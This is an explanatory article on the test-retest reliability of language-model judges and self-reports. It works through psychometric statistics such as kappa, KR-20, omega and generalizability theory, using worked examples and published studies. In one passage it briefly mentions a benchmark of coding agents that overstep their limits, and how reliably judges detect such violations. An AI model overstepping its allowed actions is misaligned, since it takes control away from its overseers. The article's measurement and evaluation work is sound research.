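# Test-Retest Reliability of Language Model Judgments and Self-Reports

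## What test-retest reliability means for a language model

Test-retest reliability is the agreement between scores from repeated administrations of the same measurement. Schools and psychologists assess it by giving people the same test twice. Retesting a language model means sending the same prompt to the same model again. Reliability matters because people now treat model outputs as measurements, such as a grade for a student's essay, a choice between two options, or a description of the model's own character. Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, has a century of theory about how far to trust such scores. Most of it applies to language models, though a few parts need to be adapted.

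Suppose a model gives an essay 7 out of ten, then gives it 5 when run again with the same prompt. Neither the essay nor the model changed between the runs, so the two-point difference comes from the measurement, not the quality of the writing. How worrying this is depends on how often such gaps occur and how widely marks vary between essays.

In three studies, models gave similar scores when they rated the same material repeatedly, and a 7 followed by a 5 on a ten-point scale would be unusual in any of them. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The variance between repeats was 1,877, which is a standard deviation of about 43 points. On a ten-point scale, two runs on the same essay would typically differ by around half a point, and a two-point gap would be more than three standard deviations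 from the mean difference of zero. *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) examined ratings that a model inferred from written feedback. Over 11,020 sessions, pairs of runs matched exactly 87% of the time and came within one point 99.9% of the time. Exact matches can be much rarer even when the gaps are small. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), repeated GPT scores for 996 student answers matched only 36% of the time but differed by an average of 0.24 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

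### True score and error

The practice of splitting a mark into truth and error began with essays. In 1888 the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth proposed treating the average judgement of competent critics as the true one, and each critic's departure from it as an error. Classical test theory, which grew out of that proposal, writes any observed score as

$$X = T + E,$$

where $X$ is the observed score, $T$ the true score and $E$ the measurement error. The true score is an average by definition. *Item Response Theory* (2021) describes it as a person's expected score over infinitely many independent sittings, on the fiction that the person forgets the questions each time. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, argues that nearly all widely used benchmarks assume this model tacitly, since they equate a system's capability with its average result.

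Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the things measured:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}.$$

Both marks contain the same $T$, so the difference between them is only error. Half the squared difference, $(7-5)^2/2 = 2$, estimates the error variance, though a single pair gives a poor estimate. If the true scores in a pile of essays have a variance of 6, reliability is 6/(6+2), or 0.75. If the essays are all about equally good, with a true-score variance of 1, the same model with the same error variance has a reliability of 1/(1+2), or 0.33. A single essay has no true-score variance, so it gives no meaningful coefficient. Reliability therefore describes a measurement applied to a particular set of things, and the same model can have different reliability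 on different tasks.

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), two models mostly gave discussion messages identical scores for respect towards groups. Their agreement coefficient was still fairly low, because nearly every message received the same score, which left little variation to correlate.

Researchers can't observe $T$, so they estimate the ratio from repeated runs. If the errors in two runs are unrelated, the runs share only the true score, and the correlation between their scores across essays equals the reliability.

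### Four kinds of reliability, and validity

The 7 and the 5 are relevant to test-retest reliability because only the run changed. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, tests this kind of reliability by having GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade the same 52 submissions four times under one grading policy. It measures how often all four runs agree.

Parallel-forms reliability is how closely the marks agree when the marking instructions are reworded without altering their meaning. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, gives the example of relabelling the answer options from letters to numbers, and explains that if results shift substantially, the instrument is measuring features of the prompt. Repeating an identical prompt cannot detect this. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) found that some models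 returned byte-for-byte the same output across 40 repeats, a correlation of 1.00, and called the result "code-stability" because the comparison included no alternate form.

Internal consistency is the degree to which the parts of a single test vary together. For example, a model's separate marks for grammar, structure and argument may rise and fall together from essay to essay, as may its answers to several items about sociability in a personality questionnaire. High reliability of one kind does not guarantee high reliability of another. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, reports that models often reach high internal consistency on closed-choice personality tests while their parallel-forms reliability stays low.

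Inter-rater reliability is the agreement between different judges. One model may give an essay 7 every time while another always gives it 5. Such differences were the larger problem in Sunkavalli's data. The models' average severity spanned 219 points out of 1,000, and severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in scores, compared with 7.8% for repeats.

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure, and none of the four kinds establishes it. *iRULER* (2026) had GPT-4.1 score each essay five times. On language use, agreement among the five runs was 0.92, while agreement between their average and human experts was 0.66. These are different coefficients, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. More generally, Sunkavalli writes that averaging repeated calls "sharpens a biased number", meaning that the score becomes more precise but stays biased.

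Internal consistency can mislead even more. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a statistical baseline that contained no language model beat all 37 models acting as survey respondents on measures of internal consistency. Lin nonetheless puts work on reliability before work on validity, since random variation in a score cannot track anything.

### Sampling, temperature and fresh context

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. It can pick the token at random according to those probabilities, or always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding.

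Temperature controls how much randomness enters the draw. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, then at temperature $\tau$ the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a high temperature spreads it more evenly across tokens. Suppose that at temperature 1 the essay has a 20% chance of being marked 5, a 30% chance of a 6 and a 50% chance of a 7. The formula gives the following:

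| Temperature | Chance of 5 | Chance of 6 | Chance of 7 | Average mark | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 24% | 66% | 6.6 | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 6.3 | 62% |
| 2 | 26% | 32% | 42% | 6.2 | 65% |

At temperature 1, half of the runs give 7, and one in five pairs of runs consists of a 7 and a 5. At temperature 0, every run should give 7, though differences in hardware and software can still change the output.

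Sunkavalli ran the main study at a temperature of 0.7, repeated part of it at 0, and attributed between 38% and 100% of the repeat variance to temperature, depending on the judge. A retest coefficient is therefore hard to interpret if the temperature isn't reported. Researchers also can't always choose the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. In the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer posted an error message according to which only the default value of 1 is allowed.

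Many models also write out reasoning before giving a mark. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that this reasoning narrows the distribution over the final mark. For GPT-4o on one benchmark, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute this to the model committing to one line of reasoning and losing its initial uncertainty. A different line of reasoning might have led to a different mark, so test-retest reliability presumably depends on the spread of marks over complete runs, including the reasoning.

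All this assumes a fresh context, meaning a new conversation that contains none of the model's earlier answers. If the second request comes in the same conversation, the model computes its next answer from text that includes the 7, so the two marks are no longer independent. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) ran one prompt eight times on the same paper, using a new context window for each run. Lin recommends programmatic access over chat websites because a website may carry over memories or custom instructions, and also warns against software that returns a stored reply, which would make reliability look perfect without a second measurement.

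### Where the human analogy breaks

People cannot take the same test twice independently, because they may remember their answers, learn from the questions, get bored, or feel unwell on the second day. Classical test theory still needs independent repetitions, so its theorists borrowed a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. In 1959 he imagined asking a Mr Brown whether he favours the United Nations, washing his brain, and asking again, many times. The proportion of favourable answers is Mr Brown's true score.

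The thought experiment can be carried out in practice with a language model. If the tests share no context, the model has no memory of the first and no mood or fatigue that could affect the second. Thousands of retests can run in parallel within minutes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) asked every questionnaire item 30 times per model, and Sunkavalli's study made 110,571 calls.

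Retesting a person after six months gives evidence about whether a trait lasts, and researchers argue over how long the interval should be. A model's weights do not change between two calls, so the interval by itself has no effect. Lin therefore describes retesting a model that keeps no state between sessions as measuring response variance, the randomness in its answers to a given input. A coefficient of 0.95 from a thousand runs in ten minutes is not evidence of constancy in the way that a person's coefficient would be.

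The time between test and retest matters when the provider replaces or alters the model. Sunkavalli found that severity on the same essays shifted by 133 points between two successive versions of Claude Sonnet. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) retested its questionnaire scales after eight months and kept the temperature at 1.0 throughout, so that a change in sampling settings would not be mistaken for a change in the answers.

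The population is different too. With people, reliability refers to differences between individuals. When a model judges essays, the equivalent is differences between essays. The equivalent is less obvious for questionnaires about the model itself, and Ye and colleagues distinguish two practices. Some researchers treat a model as one individual and check whether its answers stay the same. Others treat it as a population, prompting it to adopt many personas and calculating reliability across them. A high coefficient from the persona method shows that the test separates the personas consistently, but it doesn't show whether the model has a stable trait when no one assigns it a role.

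### What the "true score" of a model could be

If error is the distance from the true score, measuring the essay-marking model's error requires defining its true score. At least three definitions are possible, and they give different values even in the small example above.

The average of the answer distribution, 6.3 at temperature 1, is the reading closest to classical theory. Repeating the identical prompt in fresh contexts estimates it directly, with a standard error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. The average also retains more information than the most probable score, which, as *TrustJudge* (2025) points out, can be the same for different distributions. An essay that gets 7 with probability 0.6 and 8 otherwise has the same most probable score as one that gets 7 with probability 0.6 and 3 otherwise, but their averages are 7.4 and 5.4. When Wang and colleagues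 compared the two methods against human preferences, using GPT-4o and three smaller models, the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. However, the average can be a mark the model never gives, and it changes with temperature, as the table shows. The change may be small in practice. For eleven judges, Sunkavalli found average shifts of no more than 9 points in 1,000 between temperatures 0 and 0.7.

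Another reading is that the most common answer is 7. This reading suits cases where someone must act on a single verdict, such as pass or fail, and where an average of categories makes no sense. The analyst uses the same retest but counts the answers instead of averaging them. The flip rate, the share of answers that differ from the most common one, shows how dominant that answer is. If its lead is narrow, a tiny shift in probabilities can make a different answer the most common. Researchers freely mix the two readings. For example, *Improving Group Deliberation* took a majority vote over three runs to decide whether a message was relevant, but used a rounded average for its quality scores.

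A disposition that should survive rewording is the most demanding candidate. On this reading, neither 6.3 nor 7 is the true score if a harmless change to the instructions would turn it into 5. Write $\mu_w$ for the average mark under wording $w$. Ten thousand repeats of one prompt pin down $\mu_w$ almost perfectly and carry no information about how $\mu_w$ varies from one wording to the next. Only parallel forms do that. With $k$ wordings and $n$ runs of each, the error variance of the overall average is roughly

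$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{kn},$$

and raising $n$ leaves the wording term untouched. Classical theory does not supply such a disposition for free, because it defines each true score by one particular test. That two wordings tap the same thing is an extra hypothesis, and it can fail.

Questionnaire studies suggest why the choice of interpretation matters. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered three identical items twice, and 70.5% of the valid pairs matched exactly. Over a set of 35 items that each appeared in two different questionnaires, the models' average scores correlated at 0.915. Some individual answers changed, but the averages ranked the models in much the same order. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) likewise found high test-retest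 correlations for most models, but profiles differed more between English and Chinese than between repeats in one language, which repeating only the English version would not have shown.

### LLM judges and self-reports

An LLM judge is a language model that rates texts on a scale or says which of two is better. The texts are usually the outputs of models. People use judges because human annotation is slow and expensive and because, as Wang and colleagues note, judges agree well with human raters in many domains. Repeatability matters more when a result depends on many verdicts. In *Into the Unknown*, a submission passes only if every relevant item in the rubric passes. If a judge repeated each of twenty independent item ratings with 98% probability, all twenty would match on a second run only about two-thirds of the time.

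A self-report is a model's answer to a question about its own traits, preferences, states or likely behaviour. Much of the research on self-reports reuses human questionnaires, which are easy to run at scale and to score with software. Ye and colleagues cite studies that link models' personality and value scores to the safety of their outputs. Asking a model is also the most direct method available for learning some things, such as what it prefers.

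Judgments and self-reports depend on different readings of the true score. Someone who runs a fixed judge with a fixed prompt can rely largely on the average over repeats, checked against a sample of human marks. Self-reports usually have no such marks to check against, and the claims people draw from them ("this model is agreeable", "this model would rather not do that task") are about the model rather than one wording of a question. These claims require the disposition reading, and therefore parallel forms. Lin cites models that endorse both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert". A model could do that on all of a thousand identical runs, with a flip rate of zero on each item.

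## The statistics used to measure reliability, and how they mislead

Researchers usually reduce a set of repeated answers to one number. There are at least eight common statistics for this, and they aren't interchangeable. Some measure how often a model repeats its answers, others measure how closely the parts of a questionnaire vary together, and most depend heavily on which texts or questions the researchers chose. Readers can easily miss that dependence because a reliability of 0.5 looks like a property of the model alone.

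### Counting matches

Percent agreement is the chance that two runs on the same item give the same answer. If $n_{ic}$ of the $n$ runs on item $i$ gave answer $c$, and there are $N$ items, then

$$P_o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_c \frac{n_{ic}(n_{ic}-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

The flip rate measures how often a single run departs from the model's usual answer:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left(1-\frac{\max_c n_{ic}}{n}\right).$$

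A judge that passes an essay in 90% of runs has a flip rate of 10% on that essay, but two of its runs disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The flip rate also comes out too low when there are few runs, because the same runs determine which answer counts as usual. A fair coin's flip rate approaches 50% over many tosses but averages 25% over three.

Papers also use "flip" for other quantities. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) counts the verdicts that change when two answers swap places. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a flip is a verdict that changes when someone rewrites the judge's policy.

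### Cohen's kappa and the ten splits

Some matches happen by luck. A judge that passed 90% of answers at random, without reading them, would still agree with itself on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a fraction of the largest excess possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}, \qquad P_e=\sum_c p_c\,q_c,$$

where $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the shares of answer $c$ in the first and second runs. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

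Suppose a judge marks 100 answers pass or fail, then marks them again and gives the same verdict on 90. Of the other ten, five change from pass to fail and five from fail to pass. Kappa still depends on how the 90 matching verdicts divide between pass and fail.

| Pile of answers | Both pass | Both fail | Split | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly good | 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
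| Evenly mixed | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The first row is one of fourteen scenarios that Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, worked through. In the mostly good pile each run passes 90 answers and fails 10, so chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and random marking would split 18 answers. In the mixed pile each run passes 50, and random marking would split 50. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* rearranges the formula in a way that makes the comparison plain:

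$$\kappa = 1-\frac{1-P_o}{1-P_e}.$$

That is one minus the ratio of actual splits to splits expected by chance, which gives 1 − 10/18 = 0.44 and 1 − 10/50 = 0.80.

The same judge could have graded both piles. If a judge returns the wrong verdict 5.3% of the time, at random, whether an answer deserves to pass or fail, the expected counts are those in the first row when about 95% of the answers deserve to pass, and those in the second row when half do.

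The 0.44 does reflect a real problem, though. In the mostly good pile, only five of the ten answers that failed the first time failed again, compared with 45 of 50 in the mixed pile. Fails in the mostly good pile are therefore much less reliable, which matters to anyone who acts on them, and percent agreement hides this. Shankar and Bangdiwala describe an older proposal to report agreement on positive and negative verdicts separately. Doing so gives 0.94 for passes and 0.50 for fails in the mostly good pile, and 0.90 for both in the mixed pile.

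Real data can be more lopsided than the example. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) found 95.1% agreement between AI providers where chance alone would give 93.0%, so kappa was only 0.29. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, Gemini 3 Flash, used as a judge, agreed with human annotators at a kappa of 0.85 on one type of violation and −0.01 on another. The paper mainly attributes the second value to the rarity of that violation, but this is only part of the explanation. When violations are this rare, a kappa below zero also means that the judge and the annotators flagged almost none of the same cases, which is a serious failing in a judge meant to catch them.

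Statisticians have proposed coefficients that a dominant label affects less. Prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa equals $2P_o-1$, which is 0.80 for both piles. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.88 for the mostly good pile and 0.80 for the mixed one, the reverse of kappa's ranking. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values aren't comparable and that the usual labels for kappa, such as "fair", don't apply to AC1. Reporting the four counts is safer than choosing among the coefficients, since readers can compute any of them from the counts.

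Agreement and kappa can also differ because they are calculated on different sets of comparisons. Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges with human preferences on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions. Their best judge by kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched people 84.9% of the time with a kappa of 0.51, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement. But with three equally common labels (first answer better, second better, tie), chance agreement is one third, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, whereas kappa probably includes them. If people called a quarter of the comparisons ties and the judge never did, 85% agreement on the rest would be 64% overall, and kappa would be about 0.42. Balanced labels also lower chance agreement, although Norman and colleagues write that they raise it. *Measuring agreement among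 several raters* notes that kappa is higher when people use all the categories about equally often.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the comparison with chance to any number of runs, to missing answers and to numerical scales:

$$\alpha_K = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the average difference between two answers to the same item, and $D_e$ is the average difference between two answers drawn from the whole data set. For labels, the difference is 0 or 1. For marks, it is usually the squared gap, so a 7 and an 8 differ only slightly. Alpha measures how much smaller the differences within items are than those across the whole data set. Like kappa, it falls when one label dominates, and it is 0.45 and 0.80 for the two piles. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside alpha because nearly every label in a safety evaluation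 can be "no".

### Coefficients for marks and checklists

The intraclass correlation is a common choice for numerical marks. It has several versions. ICC(2,1), which *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) used on ratings of extracted legal reasoning, assumes that the same randomly drawn judges mark every text, and it describes the reliability of one judge's mark:

$$\text{ICC}(2,1)=\frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p+\sigma^2_r+\sigma^2_e}.$$

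The variance between texts is $\sigma^2_p$, the variance between the judges' average marks is $\sigma^2_r$, and $\sigma^2_e$ is everything left over. With $n$ texts and $k$ judges, researchers estimate it from the mean squares of an analysis of variance:

$$\frac{MS_p-MS_e}{MS_p+(k-1)MS_e+\frac{k}{n}(MS_r-MS_e)}.$$

An ordinary correlation ignores $\sigma^2_r$, the variance between judges. If a second judge marks every essay exactly two points below the first, the correlation between them is 1. With an essay variance of 6, ICC(2,1) is only 0.75, because the two-point gap makes $\sigma^2_r$ equal to 2. The choice between the two statistics matters less for repeated runs of one judge in fresh contexts, because there is no reason for the second run to be stricter than the first.

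Cronbach's alpha has nothing to do with Krippendorff's. It measures internal consistency, and a single administration is enough to compute it. For a total $X$ made up of $K$ items,

$$\alpha_C=\frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j\sigma^2_j}{\sigma^2_X}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2_j$ is the variance of item $j$. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is 0. If they rise and fall in perfect step, it is 1. For yes-or-no items, the item variance is $p_j(1-p_j)$, with $p_j$ the share of yes answers, and the coefficient goes by the name of KR-20, after Kuder and Richardson. Both indicate whether the items of a checklist or questionnaire rank things in a similar order. A habit of agreeing with every statement can raise them too, which is one reason why questionnaires contain reverse-keyed items.

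McDonald's omega relaxes an assumption behind Cronbach's alpha, that every item reflects the common trait equally strongly. It first fits a model in which item $i$ has a loading $\lambda_i$ on the trait, an error variance $\theta_{ii}$, and possibly errors that covary with those of other items ($\theta_{ij}$):

$$\omega=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2+\sum_i\theta_{ii}+2\sum_{i<j}\theta_{ij}}.$$

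Omega is the share of variance in the total score that the common trait explains. It equals Cronbach's alpha when the items have equal loadings and uncorrelated errors.

### Range restriction

Most of these coefficients are ratios with the variation between items somewhere in the denominator. They fall when the items resemble one another, even if the scorer has not changed, as the essay marker's reliability fell from 0.75 to 0.33. Psychometricians call this range restriction. If the error variance stays the same, a reliability of $R$ on a set with total variance $\sigma^2_X$ becomes

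$$R' = 1-(1-R)\,\frac{\sigma^2_X}{\sigma^2_{X'}}$$

on a set with total variance $\sigma^2_{X'}$. In the essay example the total variance falls from 8 to 3, and 1 − 0.25 × 8/3 is 0.33.

The two kappas differ for the same reason. With pass coded as 1 and fail as 0, ten splits in a hundred give an error variance of 0.05 in both piles, but the total variance is 0.09 in the mostly good pile and 0.25 in the mixed one. One minus the ratio of error variance to total variance gives a kappa of 0.44 (1 − 0.05/0.09) for the mostly good pile and 0.80 (1 − 0.05/0.25) for the mixed one.

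Fixed thresholds for an acceptable judge are therefore hard to defend. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) estimates the quality of each text with a statistical model and computes how much of the variation in those estimates is real. Following psychometric convention, it treats values above 0.7 as acceptable. The same judge could score above 0.7 on texts that vary widely in quality and below it on texts that are all decent.

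### The checklist study

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) compares a real judge with one that never errs to test how much of a coefficient comes from the judge. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten elements, and each answer contained a random subset of them, so the correct ("gold") verdict on every element was known without human annotation. Zhu replaced missing elements 65% of the time with a distractor, a sentence on the same topic that made a different claim.

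Claude Haiku 4.5 then gave a yes or no for every element at temperature 1. Its output was usable for 180 of the 210 answers. It got 4.72% of the element verdicts wrong on those answers, and nearly all the errors were lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the absent elements and rejected 0.1% of those present. Its total scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the correct totals.

KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the gold verdicts. A perfect scorer would therefore get about the same value as the judge, so 0.52 doesn't show that the judge's reliability is mediocre. The coefficient is low because of how Zhu made the answers. An answer that contained one element was only slightly more likely to contain another (the average correlation between elements was 0.098), and KR-20 treats this weak correlation as error, whoever does the scoring.

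Zhu says the near-tie was partly a coincidence. With only 13 questions left in the scored set, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.073 to +0.074. When Zhu added random errors to the gold verdicts at the same rates as the judge's own errors, KR-20 fell to 0.470 on average. The real judge's errors brought the coefficient back up because they tended to occur together in the same answers, which made the elements look more consistent.

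A simulation separated the answers from the judge. Each simulated answer had its own probability of containing any given element, drawn from a range centred on one half. A range of width 0 makes all answers equally good in expectation, and a width of 0.8 runs from 10% to 90%. The simulated judge flipped each verdict independently at a set error rate. These are the average KR-20 values over 60 simulations per cell:

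| Width of range | 0% errors | 4.72% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.007 | −0.011 | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.098 | 0.062 | 0.068 | −0.009 |
| 0.4 | 0.366 | 0.317 | 0.253 | 0.174 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 | 0.575 | 0.522 | 0.451 | 0.325 | 0.168 |
| 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.679 | 0.608 | 0.457 | 0.266 |

At the real judge's error rate of 4.72%, KR-20 ranges from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on which answers the judge marks. A judge that errs 10% of the time and one that errs 20% of the time get almost the same KR-20 (0.451 and 0.457) if the second marks a more varied set of answers. Making all the simulated errors lenient, like the real judge's, barely changed the range.

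Zhu recommends also computing every reliability statistic on the gold verdicts, and calls the result the gold-computed null. This is the value an error-free scorer would get on the same answers. If the judge's value is close to the null, it is not evidence about the judge. The check takes one line of code but requires labels, and anyone with labels can also calculate the judge's error rate, which is more informative. The check is mainly useful for showing what a statistic measures. On ordinary data it would be less accurate than in Zhu's study, because human labels contain errors.

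The check also turned up two statistics that are easy to mistake for the probability that a pass or fail decision is correct. The dependability index, $\Phi(\lambda)$, divides the squared distances of true scores from the pass mark $\lambda$ by those of observed scores. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often a decision based on the checklist's sample of ten elements would match one based on all the elements it might have contained.

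| Elements needed to pass | Judge's decisions that match gold | $\Phi(\lambda)$, judge | $\Phi(\lambda)$, gold | Livingston–Lewis, judge | Livingston–Lewis, gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.741 | 0.676 | 0.882 | 0.846 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.600 | 0.543 | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.759 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.917 | 0.608 | 0.673 | 0.750 | 0.769 |

At a pass mark of five, 93% of the judge's decisions were right. $\Phi(\lambda)$ was 0.60 for the judge and 0.54 for a scorer that is always right. The judge's value was higher because its leniency raised the average score to about 6, further from the pass mark, and $\Phi(\lambda)$ increases with that distance. Livingston–Lewis accuracy is useful to an exam board that wants to know whether a candidate would pass with different questions, but it attributes error from the choice of checklist to the scorer.

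Zhu proposes four lines for any report on a judge:

1. Wherever a reliability coefficient appears, describe the answers behind it: the number of checklist elements, of answers and of questions, the standard deviation of the gold totals, and the average correlation between elements.
2. Put each coefficient next to its value on the gold verdicts.
3. Call $\Phi(\lambda)$ a dependability coefficient, and never compare it numerically with an accuracy.
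4. Give the rates at which the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects elements, overall and for each line of the checklist, with confidence intervals that allow for answers to the same question being related.

Only the last of these describes the judge directly. In Zhu's data, a team could have used it to find which lines to rewrite, since five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. Unusable outputs also need reporting. If the 30 unparsed answers count as wrong decisions, accuracy at a pass mark of five drops from 0.93 to 0.80.

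The evidence comes from one judge and an artificial task, in which the same sentences recur word for word in many answers, so the 4.72% is limited evidence about other judges. The argument about KR-20 isn't affected, because it follows from the formula.

### An early use of omega

In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) made one of the first attempts to measure the consistency of a judge's repeated verdicts with a psychometric coefficient, omega. Three small open models, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters, picked the best of five responses to each of 55 questions from three benchmarks. Each model made every choice 100 times at each of five temperatures. To calculate omega, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty treated the 100 repetitions as the items of a test. Above temperature 0, omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, and many of the values were questionable or worse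 by a common rule of thumb. They concluded that a single verdict from such judges deserves little trust.

This design avoids the most serious part of Zhu's criticism. A scorer that always picked the right response would choose identically in all 100 replications and get an omega of 1, whereas KR-20 gave a perfect scorer 0.52. But a scorer that always picked the longest response would also get 1, and all three models did get 1 at temperature 0 on every benchmark. The judge, the wording and the order of the five responses stayed the same across replications, so the only error the coefficient could measure was the randomness of sampling. An earlier pilot by Zhu also reached the maximum, when two runs over 20 answers gave identical scores and a coefficient of 1.000 that "would hold regardless of judge quality".

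Omega was also lower on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, than on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty interpret this as the models' weakness in telling good answers apart. However, all five responses to the typical SQuAD question were correct, so there may have been no best one to find. When the same three models only had to mark answers right or wrong against a reference answer, omega was 0.99.

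The size of the values is puzzling as well. Omega describes the total over all 100 replications, so it should be far higher than the reliability of one run. With equal loadings, a single-run reliability of $\rho$ gives

$$\omega=\frac{100\rho}{1+99\rho},$$

and an omega of 0.70 implies a $\rho$ of 0.02, which would make each verdict close to random. That is hard to believe at a temperature of 0.25. A likelier explanation is that omega needs numbers and the verdicts were letters. The responses were in a new random order for each question, so the difference between an A and a C had no constant meaning. The paper was right that one run can mislead, but its coefficients are a poor guide to how often.

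### Generalizability theory

Classical test theory has a single error term. Generalizability theory divides it according to where the error comes from. The object of measurement is whatever the scores are meant to tell apart, such as essays. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the judge, the wording or the run. A variance component is the part of the total variation due to the object, to one facet, or to a combination. If several judges mark every essay under several wordings, the mark that judge $j$ gives essay $p$ under wording $w$ is

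$$X_{pjw}=\mu+\nu_p+\nu_j+\nu_w+\nu_{pj}+\nu_{pw}+\nu_{jw}+\nu_{pjw},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average and each $\nu$ has its own variance. A strict judge has a low $\nu_j$. A judge with a particular liking for one essay has a high $\nu_{pj}$ for it. The last term also contains whatever the design can't separate, including run-to-run noise if each judge marks only once per wording.

Which components count as error depends on the use of the scores. Relative error matters when the scores rank the essays, and it includes only the terms that affect some essays more than others. With one judge and one wording per essay, its variance is

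$$\sigma^2_\delta=\sigma^2_{pj}+\sigma^2_{pw}+\sigma^2_{pjw}.$$

Absolute error matters when a mark must stand by itself, for instance against a pass mark. It adds the differences in overall severity:

$$\sigma^2_\Delta=\sigma^2_\delta+\sigma^2_j+\sigma^2_w+\sigma^2_{jw}.$$

A judge who takes two points off every essay doesn't change the ranking but may fail half the class. The dependability coefficient, $\Phi = \sigma^2_p/(\sigma^2_p+\sigma^2_\Delta)$, counts that shift as error, while the generalizability coefficient, $\sigma^2_p/(\sigma^2_p+\sigma^2_\delta)$, does not. With the judge as the only facet, $\Phi$ for a single judge equals ICC(2,1).

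Treating a facet as fixed can hide a large error, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) shows. In the study, 30 learners of Mandarin each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails, and seven models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored all 120 texts. The object of measurement is the learner, and the facets are the task and the rater.

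| Variance component, model raters | Stories | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Learner × task | 0.130 | 0.433 |
| Learner × rater | 0.094 | 0.021 |
| Learner × task × rater, and remaining error | 0.311 | 0.396 |
| Coefficient for one rater, task fixed | 0.540 | 0.651 |
| Coefficient for one rater, any task | 0.392 | 0.289 |

The usual correlation between two raters uses a single task, so a learner who happens to do well on that task looks like a better writer. This correlation counts learner-by-task variance as true-score variance, which gives an email coefficient of (0.345 + 0.433)/1.195 = 0.651. If the score is supposed to hold for other emails, that variance is error, and the coefficient is 0.345/1.195 = 0.289. Fixing the task also makes the emails look more reliable than the stories, when they are actually less reliable. Using absolute error in the same calculation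 lowers the coefficients further, to about 0.34 for stories and 0.25 for emails.

### What one judge and one wording cannot show

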